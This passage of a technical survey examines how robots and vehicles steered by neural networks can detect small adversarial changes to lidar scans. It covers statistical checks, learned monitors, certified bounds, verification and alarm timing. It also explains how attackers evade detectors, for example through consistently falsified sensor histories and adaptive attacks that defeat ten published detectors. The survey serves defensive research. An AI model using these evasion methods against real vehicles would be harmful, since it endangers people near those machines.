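and the network chooses the class with the smallest distance. An output layer of this kind consists of radial basis functions, hence the name deep-RBF. The network also calculates the probability that the input belongs to none of the c classes:

P(reject) = 1 / [(1 + e^(λ−φ₁)) × … × (1 + e^(λ−φ_c))]

where λ is a constant. Take ten classes and λ = 5. If the features match one prototype exactly and are at a distance of 10 from the other nine, P(reject) is 0.6%. If all ten distances are 10, it is 94%.

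The researchers tested this on a one-tenth-scale car that drove at 0.5 m/s and steered using a camera. They divided the steering range into ten 6-degree classes, and the car stopped if P(reject) reached 60%. They put black lines across the track and ran the car 12 times with an ordinary network and 12 times with the deep-RBF network. The car left its lane eight times with the ordinary network. With the deep-RBF network, it left its lane twice, stopped seven times and completed the track three times.

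The deep-RBF network flagged 91% of the recorded images with the lines, and a VAE flagged 90%. The main improvement was fewer false alarms, since 96% of the deep-RBF network's alarms were genuine, compared with 89% of the VAE's. The deep-RBF network also took 44 milliseconds to steer and check on a desktop computer, while the ordinary network and the VAE together took 118.

The saving comes with coarse steering, and a robot that steers in steps of 6 degrees can't follow a corridor smoothly. The design may also be easy to defeat for an attacker who can calculate the network's slopes, because moving the features towards the prototype of a wrong class both changes the steering and lowers P(reject). The tests with black lines didn't cover this attack, because the researchers placed the lines without using any knowledge of the network.

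### Scoring the steering command

The New York University group that found the lidar weakness also developed monitors for the steering command. In their 2018 framework, Patel and colleagues used a controller monitor to compare the command with the camera image and a system monitor to compare the vehicle's movement with the command.

The controller monitor comes from a pair of neural networks trained against each other. A generator produces steering commands for a camera image, and a discriminator gives each command a score called its energy. Training lowers the energy of a human driver's commands and raises the energy of the generator's. While the vehicle drives, the software calculates the energy of evenly spaced commands across the steering range and finds the command with the lowest energy. Suppose the lowest-energy command for a straight corridor is 1 degree left, but the steering network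 has commanded 12 degrees left. The monitor raises an alarm if this 11-degree gap exceeds its threshold.

The discriminator is useful against lidar attacks mainly because it works from the camera. An attacker who alters only the lidar scan may change the steering command but does not change the camera image of a straight corridor. A discriminator that worked from the lidar scan would receive the same false distances as the steering network, and a perturbation that misleads one network often misleads another trained on the same data.

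The energy is the squared difference between a command and the discriminator's own prediction, so the monitor is in effect a second steering network, and its accuracy limits what it can detect. Suppose that, on a scale from −1 (full left) to 1 (full right), the camera-based monitor has a typical error of 0.2 and the lidar steering network one of 0.15. If those errors are independent, the two will typically differ by 0.25 even without an attack. An alarm threshold of 0.75, three times that difference, would let an attacker turn the wheels by nearly 40% of their full range without raising an alarm. Averaging the difference over several commands would allow a lower threshold but delay the alarm. At a junction, left and right may both be correct, but the monitor accepts only commands near its single prediction.

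The system monitor predicts the next camera image from the last four images and the steering commands. It makes one prediction for each of 15 possible commands and compares each with the image that actually arrives, using

dissimilarity = (1 − SSIM) / 2

where SSIM, the structural similarity, is 1 for identical images. If the best match belongs to a command far from the one the robot issued, something has gone wrong between the command and the movement, such as a slippery floor or a broken steering motor. This monitor would probably miss an attack on the lidar. The deceived network commands a left turn, the robot turns left, and the next image fits the command perfectly.

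The evidence for the framework is thin. Although the UGV carried a lidar, both monitors used only camera images. To create anomalies, a person overrode the controller and either drove straight where the corridor turned right or turned left too early. The UGV hit a wall in both cases. These errors are far larger than many harmful deviations. Patel and colleagues show plots in which the gap grows in such cases and stays small in normal driving, but they give no detection rate, false alarm rate or delay, and they didn't test the framework against their own lidar perturbations.

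The group continued this line of work in a journal paper, Patel, Saridena and colleagues (2020), *Learning-Based Real-Time Process-Aware Anomaly Monitoring for Assured Autonomy*.

### Policies that discount a sensor

A network can learn to rely less on a sensor that seems unreliable, rather than raise an alarm. *Learning End-to-end Multimodal Sensor Policies for Autonomous Navigation* (2017) describes Sensor Dropout, a randomized training technique that makes a driving policy less sensitive to any one group of sensors. Combined with a penalty for erratic actions, the technique cut the performance loss in noisy conditions from 50% to 10%.

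*An Attentional Recurrent Neural Network for Occlusion-Aware Proactive Anomaly Detection* (2023) presents ROAR, an anomaly detector for field robots that learns to recognise when something blocks a sensor. It combines sensor data and the robot's planned actions with a summary of the robot's earlier state, which reduces false alarms when sensors are briefly covered. However, a blocked sensor is much easier to recognise than one that reports plausible but false distances.

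*Conquering Ghosts* (Jin, Han and Wang, 2022) tests a simulated car that receives a list of surrounding vehicles, some of which don't exist. Because real drivers react to one another, a network estimates how reliable each vehicle's data are by comparing its path with the road and with its neighbours' paths. The driving policy uses this estimate when it calculates steering, acceleration and braking. The same check wouldn't work on a robot that steers from raw distances, because the robot has no list of vehicles and a false wall has no path to compare.

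*Benchmarking Deep Reinforcement Learning for Navigation in Denied Sensor Environments* (Wisniewski, Chatzithanos and colleagues, 2024) shows what a policy may learn from bad lidar data. The researchers simulated a robot that had to reach a goal in a 10 by 10 m maze using 20 lidar distances and the exact direction and distance of the goal. Inside rectangular zones, random noise of up to 5 m disturbed the lidar readings. They trained one policy without noise and another with noise zones 3 m wide, both with PPO, a standard learning method. The table shows how 100 runs with each policy ended.

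| Training | Noise in the test | Reached the goal | Crashed | Ran out of time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No noise | None | 79 | 21 | 0 |
| No noise | 7 m zone | 26 | 24 | 50 |
| 3 m zones | None | 69 | 31 | 0 |
| 3 m zones | 7 m zone | 49 | 51 | 0 |

Training with noise nearly doubled the number of successes in the noisy maze, but it also more than doubled the crashes. The policy trained on clean data tended to stand still when its readings made no sense, whereas the policy trained with noise kept driving. Wisniewski and colleagues trace this to the scoring, which penalised running out of time as heavily as a crash. Success rate alone would make the noise-trained policy look more robust, but standing still is often preferable for a real UGV. Training with noise generally didn't help when the policy was trained with TD3, another learning method.

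### Large random noise and small chosen changes

A policy that copes with metres of random noise may still fail under a 2 cm perturbation chosen by an attacker. In the linear steering example, random noise of 30 cm on each of the 1,000 beams typically changes the steering by about 0.095 rad, and an attacker who chooses the direction of every change gets the same result with 9.5 mm per beam. Passing a test with 30 cm of random noise therefore shows only that the network tolerates chosen changes of about 1 cm. With the simulated robot's 20 readings, the attacker's advantage would fall from a factor of about 32 to about 4.5.

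Learned discounting adds a further difficulty because it depends on the network detecting that the data are bad. Noise of several metres turns a flat wall into a scatter of points, and a policy can learn to stop relying on the lidar when it receives such a scan. A 2 cm perturbation leaves the wall looking like a wall, so the policy still gives the lidar full weight and steers by the false distances.

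## How small a perturbation can be detected

Unlike a message authentication code, a check that tests the distances themselves has to distinguish an attack from ordinary measurement error, so it cannot detect perturbations below some size. That size depends on how accurate the check's reference is, how many beams it combines, and how well the robot's builder knows the errors.

### An illustration with 1,000 beams

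The figures in this example are hypothetical. A lidar measures 1,000 distances per scan, each with an independent, normally distributed random error that has a standard deviation of 3 cm. An attacker shifts every reading by 1.5 cm, lengthening some and shortening others so that their effects on the steering add up. On a single beam, this shift is half the standard deviation, which is too small to distinguish from random error.

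Suppose the check somehow knows the true distance to every surface. It divides each residual r by the standard deviation σ, squares the result, and adds up all 1,000:

T = (r₁/σ)² + … + (r₁₀₀₀/σ)²

On clean scans, T averages 1,000 with a standard deviation of about 45. The attack adds (1.5/3)², or 0.25, per beam, for a total of 250, or 5.6 standard deviations. If the alarm threshold is three standard deviations above the clean average, the check flags about 98% of attacked scans and between 0.1% and 0.2% of clean ones.

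Real robots have less accurate references. At 5 m, the example robot's stereo cameras have an error of 7.4 cm, which combines with the lidar's 3 cm to give a σ of 8.0 cm. With this σ, the attack adds only 35 to T, or 0.8 standard deviations, and the same threshold detects fewer than 2% of attacked scans.

Adding up T over 15 scans would bring the attack to three standard deviations, but only if the builder knows the noise almost exactly. If the true σ is 8.2 cm instead of the assumed 8.0 cm, the variance is 5% larger than assumed and T rises by 50 on every clean scan, which is more than the attack adds. Stereo error varies by more than that with light, texture and distance, and adding more scans increases the effect of the wrong variance along with that of the attack.

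A more sensitive test uses the steering network's weights. In the linear steering example, the command is a weighted sum of the readings, so the check can compute the same weighted sum of the residuals:

D = w₁r₁ + … + w₁₀₀₀r₁₀₀₀

The noise largely cancels in this sum, while the attacker's shifts add up. Even with the stereo reference, D moves by about 5.9 standard deviations, and the check flags more than 99% of attacked scans. D is the difference between the steering command computed from the lidar and the one computed from the cameras' distances, so an attacker can't change the steering of a linear network without changing D by the same amount.

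| Reference | Test | Effect of a 1.5 cm shift | Shift flagged half the time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Perfect | Sum of squares, T | 5.6 standard deviations | 1.1 cm |
| Perfect | Steering direction, D | 15.8 standard deviations | 0.3 cm |
| Stereo | Sum of squares, T | 0.8 standard deviations | 2.9 cm |
| Stereo | Steering direction, D | 5.9 standard deviations | 0.8 cm |

### When the errors are not independent

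The good result for D depends on errors being independent between beams, and stereo errors usually aren't. On the example robot, neighbouring beams land about 5 pixels apart in the image, so stereo software that matches patches 11 pixels wide uses many of the same pixels for both. If the beams came in groups of five with identical errors and weights of the same sign, the 5.9 standard deviations would shrink to 2.7. If the weights alternate in sign from beam to beam, the shared error mostly cancels and the test improves.

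Miscalibration is worse because it affects many beams in the same way on every scan, so averaging doesn't remove it. Even without an attack, an error of only 1 cm on each beam moves D by four standard deviations if the pattern of errors lines up with the weights. This could easily happen with a network that steers mainly by one wall, since a slightly turned sensor produces errors in the same direction along the whole wall. Arzberger and Tavakoli Kolagari note that vibration can shift points, and that an attacker could shift them by hitting the sensor.

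The illustration also uses a stereo reference for all 1,000 beams, but the example robot's cameras cover only 255. This smaller coverage would reduce the effect on D from 5.9 to 3.0 standard deviations.

Applying the test to a real network requires running the network twice per scan, once on the lidar distances and once on distances from the cameras. A network trained on lidar may respond oddly to the blurred edges and gaps in stereo data. The two outputs would then differ even without an attack, and the detection threshold would have to be set above that normal difference. Comparing the outputs still looks more promising for small perturbations than another general measure of how unusual a scan is, because the attacker has to change the network's output.

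### What published tests have covered

The published checks were designed to detect much larger changes. The table gives the smallest change to the lidar data for which each check has a reported result.

| Check | Smallest change tested | Result |
|---|---|---|
| CARLO (Sun and colleagues) | False car of up to 200 points, 5 to 8 m ahead | Attack success fell from about 80% to 5.5% |
| Shadow-Catcher | False car, cyclist or pedestrian, 5 to 8 m ahead | 94% detected, 6.9% false alarms per object |
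| 3D-TC2 | False pedestrian of up to 200 points | 47% to 57% detected, about 20% of clean scans flagged |
| ADoPT | False car of up to 64 points | 85% detected, 9% of clean scans flagged |
| Stereo comparison on KITTI | False obstacle less than 1.5 m wide | Lower detection rate than the nearly 100% for wider obstacles |
| Watermark with a secret key | One object inserted or removed | Nearly 99% of insertions and 64 of 68 removals detected |
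| RIDS | Lidar partly blocked, so one wall's distance was wrong | Detected after 0.55 seconds |
| ISD-SLAM | False wall that moves between scans | 97% detected in simulation |

None of these tests shifted real readings by an amount within the lidar's stated accuracy. No detection rate for such a change appears to have been published for any vehicle, although a little-known test may exist. The closest result is from RIDS, which missed shifts of less than 2 cm in the Khepera robot's position, but those shifts were in motion-capture data.

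The newer ATLAS benchmark follows the same pattern. Its smallest attacks add 100 points or remove a sector 10 degrees wide. Zhang and colleagues modelled the benchmark on equipment that an attacker could use from the roadside, citing a laser system that injected 4,200 points and a device that injected 16,000 using electromagnetic interference. This is sensible for a benchmark of physical attacks, but it leaves out malicious firmware, which can make small changes that authentication doesn't catch. A robot's only defences against such firmware may be the kinds of checks that nobody has tested on changes that small.

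Research on attacks has gone much further down in size. Patel and colleagues misled their UGV with changes smaller than the sensor's accuracy, and Anagnostopoulos and colleagues shifted points by as little as 1 cm. The second attack also has a built-in tendency to avoid detection. Its software searches for shifts δ that increase the object detector's error, while penalising

δ₁² + δ₂² + … + δₙ²

In the 1,000-beam illustration, T rises by exactly this sum divided by σ². An attacker who uses this penalty only to keep the scan looking natural therefore also keeps T low.

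*Comprehensive Robustness Analysis of LiDAR-based 3D Object Detection in Autonomous Driving* (2026) finds that Waymo scans, from a 64-beam lidar, are more susceptible to fine-grained changes than nuScenes scans, from a 32-beam lidar. This fits the linear steering example, where the attacker's advantage over noise grows with the square root of the number of beams. The power of T and D grows at the same rate, so a denser lidar helps the attacker and the check about equally, as long as the reference covers the extra beams. However, the two datasets differ in more than density, and neither study tested steering.

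The same paper reports that detectors based on vertical columns of points resist small shifts well. Gkillas and colleagues found that PointPillars, a detector of that type, resists them poorly, so the smallest harmful shift evidently depends on more than the type of network.

### Attacks with no size limit

In *Attacks on Perception-Based Control Systems*, Khazraei, Pfister and Pajic (2022) put no limit on the size of the perturbation and ask when an attack can drive a vehicle off course while evading every possible detector.

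One definition of a stealthy attack compares a detector's detection rate with its false alarm rate. An attack is strictly stealthy if no detector flags attacked data more often than clean data. It is ε-stealthy if no detector's detection rate exceeds its false alarm rate by more than ε. If ε is 0.05, any detector that flags 5% of clean data can flag at most 10% of attacked data.

This standard is hard to meet for an attacker who does not tamper with the reference. In the 1,000-beam illustration, the attacker could shift each beam by only about 0.6 mm while keeping ε at 0.1 against the stereo comparison on a single scan. That shift turns the steering by about a third of a degree, and holding it for many scans would reveal it.

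Khazraei and colleagues' attacker does better by falsifying everything consistently. Suppose a robot drives along the middle of a corridor, and let x be its true state, meaning its position and heading. The attacker sends the controller the readings that the sensors would produce at a false state

e = x − s

where s is a small offset. If s is 1 mm to the left, the readings show the robot 1 mm too far right, and the controller steers left to correct. The attacker then lets s grow according to the equations that describe how the vehicle moves without steering corrections:

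s(t+1) = f(s(t))

The controller keeps the false state near the middle of the corridor, with the usual small wobbles, while the real robot moves away by s. The data a detector receives looks like data from an ordinary drive.

The proof compares attacked data with clean data using the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of the difference between two probability distributions. If the divergence over the whole history stays below ln(1/(1 − ε²)), the attack is ε-stealthy. For vehicles with linear dynamics, and for other vehicles when the attacker knows the true state exactly, the bound on the divergence shrinks with the square of the initial offset. In these cases, the attacker can make detection as unlikely as desired by starting with a smaller offset and waiting longer.

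The attack is possible if the vehicle's small errors would keep growing without steering corrections and its controller reliably returns it to its intended path. A controller that corrects errors faster makes the attack harder to detect, because the false state settles sooner into the pattern of a normal drive.

The researchers simulated a car that used camera images and a heading sensor to stay in its lane at 25 m/s. One network steered, and another estimated the car's position in the lane for the anomaly detectors. The attacker shifted the images sideways, starting with an offset of 1 mm in position and 0.001 radians in heading. At that speed, the heading offset alone moves the car 2.5 cm sideways every second, or 75 cm in half a minute. Over 1,000 runs, a chi-squared detector and a CUSUM detector, both set to a 5% false alarm rate, raised alarms no more often during the attack than before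 it.

### What the attacker needs

Khazraei and colleagues assume an attacker who knows how the vehicle moves and can alter the physical sensors as well as the camera or lidar. They doubt that lasers could produce suitable readings, so they expect the attacker to work through firmware, driver software or the data link. Their theorems show that suitable false readings exist but don't give a way to compute them.

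In a bare corridor, an attacker could fairly easily compute the distances a lidar would record from a shifted position, because a few lines of geometry give the distance to each wall. In a furnished room, a robot 75 cm to one side would record surfaces that the real lidar can't reach from where it is, such as the far side of a cabinet, so the attacker would need a map of the room or recordings made in advance.

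A gyroscope the attacker has not tampered with would expose the attack, because its heading would disagree with the one in the false scans. The earlier corridor drift of 1 mm per scan was detectable in principle because the attacker did not alter the encoder or gyroscope readings. The theory is therefore best read as a limit on checks whose inputs the attacker controls completely. It gives a strong reason to keep one sensor out of the attacker's reach, and a robot with such a sensor may still be able to detect manipulation.

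The size of a change is a poor measure of how detectable it is. A false scan that is wrong by 75 cm can match everything expected of a real scan, while a jagged 2 cm pattern leaves at least a statistical trace.

### Attackers who design around the detector

Many researchers have tried to detect perturbed inputs with a second network or a statistical test on the input. Carlini and Wagner (2017), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Easily Detected*, examined ten such detectors and found a way around all of them. The detectors protected networks that classified images from two standard datasets, MNIST (handwritten digits) and CIFAR-10 (small colour photographs).

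Carlini and Wagner tested ten detectors against attackers with three levels of knowledge. The least informed attacker doesn't know that a detector exists, yet even against this attacker, six of the ten were much less effective than their designers believed. The second attacker knows how the designers trained the detector but has to build a substitute and hope that attacks on the substitute also work on the original. The best informed attacker knows the detector completely.

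One detector was a second network trained to separate clean images from perturbed ones. On images of digits, it detected 98% of attacks by someone unaware of it. Carlini and Wagner then combined the classifier and the detector into one function whose possible outputs were the ten digits and "attack detected". They searched for the smallest change that made this function output a chosen wrong digit, which meant the change also evaded the detector. The search succeeded every time, and the changes were only about 10% larger than those needed without the detector.

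If a monitor on a steering network offered equally little protection, an attacker who needed 2 cm per beam without the monitor would need 2.2 cm with it. Of the ten detectors, five added no robustness against a fully informed attacker, three added a little, and two helped only on the simple digit images. The researchers also found that the obvious way to set up the search often failed and made a detector look much stronger than it was, so one failed adaptive attack is weak evidence that a detector is robust.

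### What perfect detection would imply

Tramèr (2021) gives a reason to expect that detecting adversarial perturbations will remain difficult. *Detecting Adversarial Examples Is (Nearly) As Hard As Classifying Them* proves that a detector that works for every change up to size ε can be turned into a classifier that gives the right answer for every change up to ε/2.

Suppose an attacker has moved an input by at most ε/2 and the detector rejects it. The new classifier searches all inputs within ε/2 of the rejected one until it finds one that the detector accepts, then returns that input's label. The search always succeeds because the original clean input is within range. The accepted input is at most ε/2 + ε/2 = ε from the original. The detector is reliable over that distance, so the label must be correct.

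Searching every nearby input would take far too long for such a classifier to be useful in practice. Tramèr instead uses the result to test whether claims about detectors are plausible. The classifier needs no more training data than the detector, and he argues that lack of data limits robust classifiers more than lack of computing power. A detector that implies a classifier far better than any in existence should therefore arouse suspicion. Twelve of the 14 published detectors he examined implied such a classifier.

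Tramèr also proves the reverse. A classifier that is robust up to ε/2 yields a slow detector that is robust up to ε.

His proof covers class labels, but the first construction also works for a steering angle if "correct" means within a stated tolerance. Suppose a monitor guarantees that, for any change up to 3 cm per beam, it either rejects the scan or the steering stays within 2 degrees of the clean command. Then a slow search could keep the steering within 2 degrees of the clean command for any change up to 1.5 cm per beam, without rejecting any scans. If a builder doubts that a network could be trained to do this, they have equal reason to doubt the monitor's guarantee.

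### From image classifiers to lidar steering

These results apply most directly to monitors that read the same scan as the steering network, such as autoencoders and networks that can reject their input. An attacker who can calculate the steering network's gradients can usually calculate the monitor's too, and search for a change that alters the steering without triggering the monitor. A TiM571 scan has about 810 distances, close to the 784 pixels in a digit image, so the attacker has similar freedom to spread a change thinly across the inputs.

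The attacks and Tramèr's argument are much less informative about checks that use information from outside the scan, such as stereo depth, wheel speeds or authentication tags. The attacks search over changes to one input, and Tramèr's argument lets the classifier search over the same input. An attacker who knows the check but can't alter the outside information can work out how large a change will pass, but is still bound by that limit.

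Manipulating a vehicle's steering through its lidar is also harder than causing a single stored image to be mislabeled. The vehicle moves, so a change calculated for one scan may have little effect on the next, and at 15 scans a second the attacker has 67 milliseconds to calculate another. A steering error of 2 degrees on one scan has no noticeable effect, so an attacker may need to stay below the alarm threshold for dozens of scans, while evidence builds up in a cumulative test. It is unknown how much these obstacles help, because the published tests of steering monitors didn't include an attacker who tried to evade the monitors.

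### Limiting the effect of what goes unnoticed

If every check misses changes below some size, a builder can try to limit the harm those changes can do. In the linear steering example, with weights of 0.01 radians per metre, a check that compares each beam separately with stereo, with a threshold of three standard deviations, would pass a 24 cm shift on every beam. Together, these shifts could change the steering by 2.4 radians, which is more than a vehicle's wheels can normally turn.

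The sum of squares, T, would limit the undetected steering change to about 0.29 radians, or 17 degrees. The test along the steering direction, D, would limit it to 0.076 radians, or about 4 degrees. An attack exactly at the threshold has a 50% chance of escaping detection on each scan. For a corridor robot, a brief change of 4 degrees may be tolerable, but 17 degrees probably isn't.

For a real network, the quantity to calculate is the largest possible change in the output over all inputs within a given distance. Calculating it exactly is NP-complete, which in practice makes it too slow to do while driving. Certification methods instead calculate a guaranteed upper bound, which may be larger than the true maximum but never smaller.

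Lütjens, Everett and How (2019), in *Certified Adversarial Robustness for Deep Reinforcement Learning*, used such a method on a simulated robot that avoids a pedestrian. The robot moved at 1 m/s and chose among 11 headings, from 30 degrees left to 30 degrees right. For each heading, its network estimated a value that combined the chance of reaching the goal with the risk of a collision.

The method starts with a range for each input, such as a pedestrian's position give or take ε, and carries the ranges through the network layer by layer. The difficult parts are units that output zero for negative inputs and pass positive ones through unchanged. If a unit's input could be anywhere from −1 to 3, the unit may be on or off. The method then encloses both possibilities between two straight lines. Once straight lines have replaced every uncertain unit, the lowest possible value of a heading has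 the form

Q_low = A₁s₁ + … + Aₙsₙ + c − (ε₁|A₁| + … + εₙ|Aₙ|)

where s is the observed input, and A and c come from the network's weights and the straight lines. The subtracted part has the same form as the worst case for the linear steering network. Each input has its own ε, because an error of 0.1 in a position and 0.1 in a speed aren't comparable.

The robot then chooses the heading with the highest guaranteed value instead of the highest estimated value. If a gap beside the pedestrian looks safe only when the reported position is exactly right, its guaranteed value is low and the robot takes a wider path. In simulation, a robot using the ordinary network collided more often as the researchers increased the noise or the attack, and raising the assumed ε reduced collisions.

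The guarantee covers the network's estimates, so it is only as reliable as they are. The inputs were also a few positions, velocities and sizes, not a lidar scan. With 1,000 beams, the subtracted part has 1,000 terms, and the straight-line approximations loosen the bound further. The lowest guaranteed values could easily become too low to distinguish a safe heading from a dangerous one.

### Verifying a lidar-steered car

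Ivanov, Carpenter and colleagues (2019), in *Case Study*, tried to verify a whole vehicle that steers by lidar. The vehicle, a small F1/10 racing car, drove through corridors with right-angle turns. A neural network took the lidar distances as input and output a steering angle of up to 15 degrees either way.

Verification here means calculating every position the car could reach. The researchers let the car start anywhere in a 20 cm range in the middle of the corridor and tracked its possible positions for 7 seconds, long enough for the car to take one turn at up to about 2.4 m/s. If none of those positions came within 30 cm of a wall, the car was safe in the model.

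A full scan from the car's lidar has 1,081 beams, but the verification tool, Verisig, could handle only about 40, with a network of two layers of up to 128 units each. The network took up only about a tenth of the computing time. Most of the time went to the beams, because near a corner a small uncertainty in the car's position means a beam could hit either of two walls. The tool has to follow both cases, and the number of cases can grow exponentially with the number of beams.

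Those were the limits of the researchers' tools in 2019, and they applied to unperturbed readings. The model calculates each distance exactly from the car's position and the walls, with no allowance for noise or tampering. Allowing each reading to be wrong by 3 cm would widen the range of possible steering commands at every step, and with it the range of positions to check.

This omission mattered in tests with the real car. After Ivanov and colleagues covered all the reflective surfaces, about 90% of runs were safe, and faulty lidar readings caused the remaining crashes. The car crashed more often with the surfaces uncovered. They reproduced the failures in simulation by adding the same patterns of bad readings, but couldn't train a network that was robust to them. These faults were large, and nobody had chosen them to do harm.

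Using only 40 beams could help against small perturbations, because fewer beams reduce the attacker's advantage over noise. But 40 beams over 270 degrees are almost 7 degrees apart, so only one or two would hit a box 35 cm wide and 2 m away. An attacker who can't turn the car by adding 2 cm to every reading might still turn it by changing two readings by several metres.

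## Raising the alarm before the vehicle moves

A check that flags an altered scan protects the robot only if the alarm leaves enough time to respond. That time depends on how fast the robot is moving, how sharply it can turn and how close it is to an obstacle.

Take a robot with 50 cm between its axles, driving along a corridor with 50 cm of free space on either side. Its front wheels turn by at most 20 degrees, so its tightest circle has a radius of 1.37 m. If an attacker makes the steering network turn the wheels all the way, the robot hits the wall after about 1.2 m of travel, or slightly sooner because of its own length. To avoid that, it needs

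v × (t_alarm + t_response) + v² / (2a) ≤ 1.2 m

where v is its speed, a its braking deceleration, t_alarm the detection delay and t_response the time until the brakes take hold. With a at 2 m/s², the robot needs 25 cm to stop from 1 m/s, which leaves nearly a second for the alarm and the response. From 2 m/s it needs a full metre to stop, and the remaining 20 cm pass in a tenth of a second.

### One control cycle

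Just collecting a scan takes time. The F1TENTH racing cars carry a Hokuyo lidar that delivers 40 scans a second, according to *Optimizing Real-Time Performances for Timed-Loop Racing under F1TENTH* (2022), so each sweep takes 25 ms. A lidar that delivers 10 scans a second takes 100 ms per sweep.

*Efficient Autonomous Navigation of a Quadruped Robot in Underground Mines* (2026) reports a median delay of 176 ms from scan to command over 20 trials on a four-legged robot. The driver software for the VLP-16 lidar took about 84 ms, probably because it waits for most of a rotation. Motion estimation took 8 ms, terrain analysis 41 ms, path planning 29 ms and the final command less than 1 ms. A steering network would replace most of the steps after the driver software.

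The wheels then take time to turn. *End-to-End Latency Measurement Methodology for Connected and Autonomous Vehicle Teleoperation* (2026) estimates this delay at about 270 ms for a remotely driven vehicle. The researchers couldn't measure the delay directly, so they subtracted the other delays from a total of 306 ms. A small robot's servo is probably faster.

| Step | Duration | System |
|---|---|---|
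| One sweep of the lidar | 25 ms | F1TENTH car |
| Lidar driver | about 84 ms | Four-legged robot with a VLP-16 |
| Passing the scan through an extra program | up to 2.5 ms | Volkswagen Passat |
| Checking a watermark | 32 ms | Laptop processor |
| Steering network with a built-in check | 44 ms | Desktop computer, for a one-tenth-scale car |
| Steering actuator | about 270 ms | Remotely driven vehicle |

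These figures come from different machines, so their sum doesn't describe any one robot. They suggest, though, that a 30 ms check lengthens the cycle only modestly.

The time needed to send a lidar scan to another computer depends on the size of the scan. *A Faster and More Reliable Middleware for Autonomous Driving Systems* (2025) describes a full-size vehicle whose lidar produces 115,200 points per scan. At 12 bytes per point, sending one scan over gigabit Ethernet takes about 11 ms. Sending the 810 distances from a TiM571 scan takes well under a millisecond. Transfer time matters more if the neural network runs off the vehicle, as in *A Hardware-Partitioned micro-ROS Mini-Vehicle for Operator-Supervised Neural Driving* (2026), where the small car carries only two microcontrollers.

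### Holding the scan or checking in parallel

A blocking check holds each scan until the scan passes, so an altered scan that fails never reaches the steering network. If the check takes 30 ms and the network takes 40 ms, the steering command is ready after 70 ms.

A parallel check starts at the same time as the network. A gate in front of the actuator holds the command until the check finishes, so the command can leave after 40 ms. This requires the software to label each command with the scan it came from. If the check is slower than the network, the gate must either wait or release the command and cancel it later. ADoPT, which compares each scan with the previous ten, takes 2.1 seconds. By then, a robot that scans 10 times a second has carried out about 20 more commands.

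The four-legged robot runs its map-based localization in parallel, so its control doesn't wait for that step, which takes a median of 100 ms and occasionally 1.1 seconds. If a security check were delayed that long, the vehicle would drive on unchecked scans for 1.1 seconds. An attacker might even cause the delay, since a check such as Shadow-Catcher takes longer when the scan contains more objects.

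A blocking check has a stricter limit, because it has to keep up with the lidar. If the check takes 110 ms per scan and scans arrive every 100 ms, each scan waits 10 ms longer than the one before. After a minute the robot steers by scans more than five seconds old, unless the software discards some. Lambertenghi and colleagues ran into this limit when they altered live scans on the Passat. Their full physical models of snow and fog were too slow, so they wrote simpler versions that could process more than five scans a second.

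Even a check that keeps up delays every command slightly. In *SWIFT* (2026), a delay of 100 ms caused a modest loss in driving performance for one camera-based system in simulation. The simulated car held its previous steering, throttle and brake commands until each new command took effect. This is reassuring for a check that takes 30 ms, though a robot in a narrow corridor has less room for late corrections than a car on a road.

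Blocking also loses much of its advantage when the alarm requires evidence from several scans. The software can either hold the first suspicious scan until the third arrives, which delays the steering by 0.2 seconds, or let the first two scans through.

### False alarms in an hour of driving

At 10 scans a second, a check examines 36,000 scans an hour. With a 1% false alarm rate, it flags 360 clean scans. A robot that stopped for five seconds each time would stand still for half the hour.

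Requiring three flagged scans in a row cuts false alarms to about 0.04 an hour (36,000 scans × 0.01³), if the errors are independent. But the third flag comes 0.2 seconds after the first, and a robot moving at 2 m/s has travelled 0.4 m by then, so the alarm would come too late in the corridor example.

The delay is longer if the check sometimes misses an altered scan. If it flags each altered scan with 80% probability, the third consecutive flag comes on average at about the fifth scan. At 50%, it comes on average at the 14th, 1.3 seconds after the attack began.

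Real errors are rarely independent, because whatever confused the check once is usually still in view on the next scan. Suppose the check still flags 1% of clean scans, but each false flag has an 80% chance of being followed by another. The 360 false flags an hour then come in about 72 runs, averaging five scans each. Of those runs, 64% last at least three scans, which makes 46 false alarms an hour, more than a thousand times the estimate for independent errors. To choose sensibly how many flags in a row should raise the alarm, a builder has to measure how long runs of false flags last on recorded drives.

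Another option is to raise the alarm only when two different checks flag the same scan, which adds no waiting time. If each check has a false alarm rate of 1% and their errors are unrelated, 3.6 false alarms an hour remain. However, an attacker then has to pass only one of the two checks to avoid the alarm.

### Detection deadlines

A fixed rule that is fast enough for a narrow corridor will raise needless alarms in an open hall. Akowuah and Kong (2021), in *Real-Time Adaptive Sensor Attack Detection in Autonomous Cyber-Physical Systems*, adjust the detector to the time available before a detection deadline, which is the earliest moment the vehicle could enter an unsafe state.

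The software estimates the deadline for raising the alarm from the fastest rise and fall of each sensor's readings in recorded drives. If a car is travelling at 50 km/h, any speed above 70 km/h is unsafe, and its speed never rose faster than 8 km/h per second in those drives, the deadline is 2.5 seconds away. The software repeats this calculation for every sensor and uses the shortest result.

The detector uses the same CUSUM test as SAVIOR, the motion monitor for small vehicles. The alarm threshold stays fixed, while the software adjusts the allowance λ, which the test subtracts from the size of each residual. Before the drive, the researchers measure how long the detector takes to detect simulated attacks at different values of λ and store the results in a lookup table. During the drive, the software looks up a λ with a detection time that meets the current deadline. When the vehicle is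 close to danger, the software uses a small λ, which triggers the alarm sooner but causes more false alarms.

Akowuah and Kong tested this on about 2.5 hours of recordings from a passenger car, with 20 readings a second and no lidar data. As λ rose from 0.2 to 0.8, the detection delay rose from 0.30 to 1.40 seconds for a constant added error and from 0.42 to 4.63 seconds for replayed data. The results for a gradual change are inconsistent. The text gives 0.25 as the largest λ that meets a one-second deadline, but the table of delays lists 1.57 seconds at 0.2. The lookup table covers only the attacks Akowuah and Kong simulated, and they assume the attacker doesn't know about the detector.

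Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2022), in *Adaptive Window-Based Sensor Attack Detection for Cyber-Physical Systems*, calculate the deadline from a model of how the vehicle moves:

x(t+1) = A x(t) + B u(t) + v(t)

Here x is the vehicle's state, such as its position and speed, u is the command, v is a disturbance of limited size, and A and B are fixed matrices. The software starts from a trusted state and calculates a box that contains every state the vehicle could reach in one step with any permitted command. It repeats this for two steps, three steps and so on, until the box touches the unsafe region. The last step before that is the deadline. Because the box is larger than the true set of reachable states, the calculated deadline may be earlier than the true one.

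The detector averages residuals over a window as long as the deadline. When the deadline gets shorter, the software retests recent readings with the shorter window so that none goes unchecked.

Researchers tested the adaptive detector on a small radio-controlled car driving at 4 m/s by adding 2.5 m/s to its measured speed. The detector raised an alarm at the first step, within about 50 ms. A detector with a fixed 30-step window raised its alarm after the car had reached an unsafe speed.

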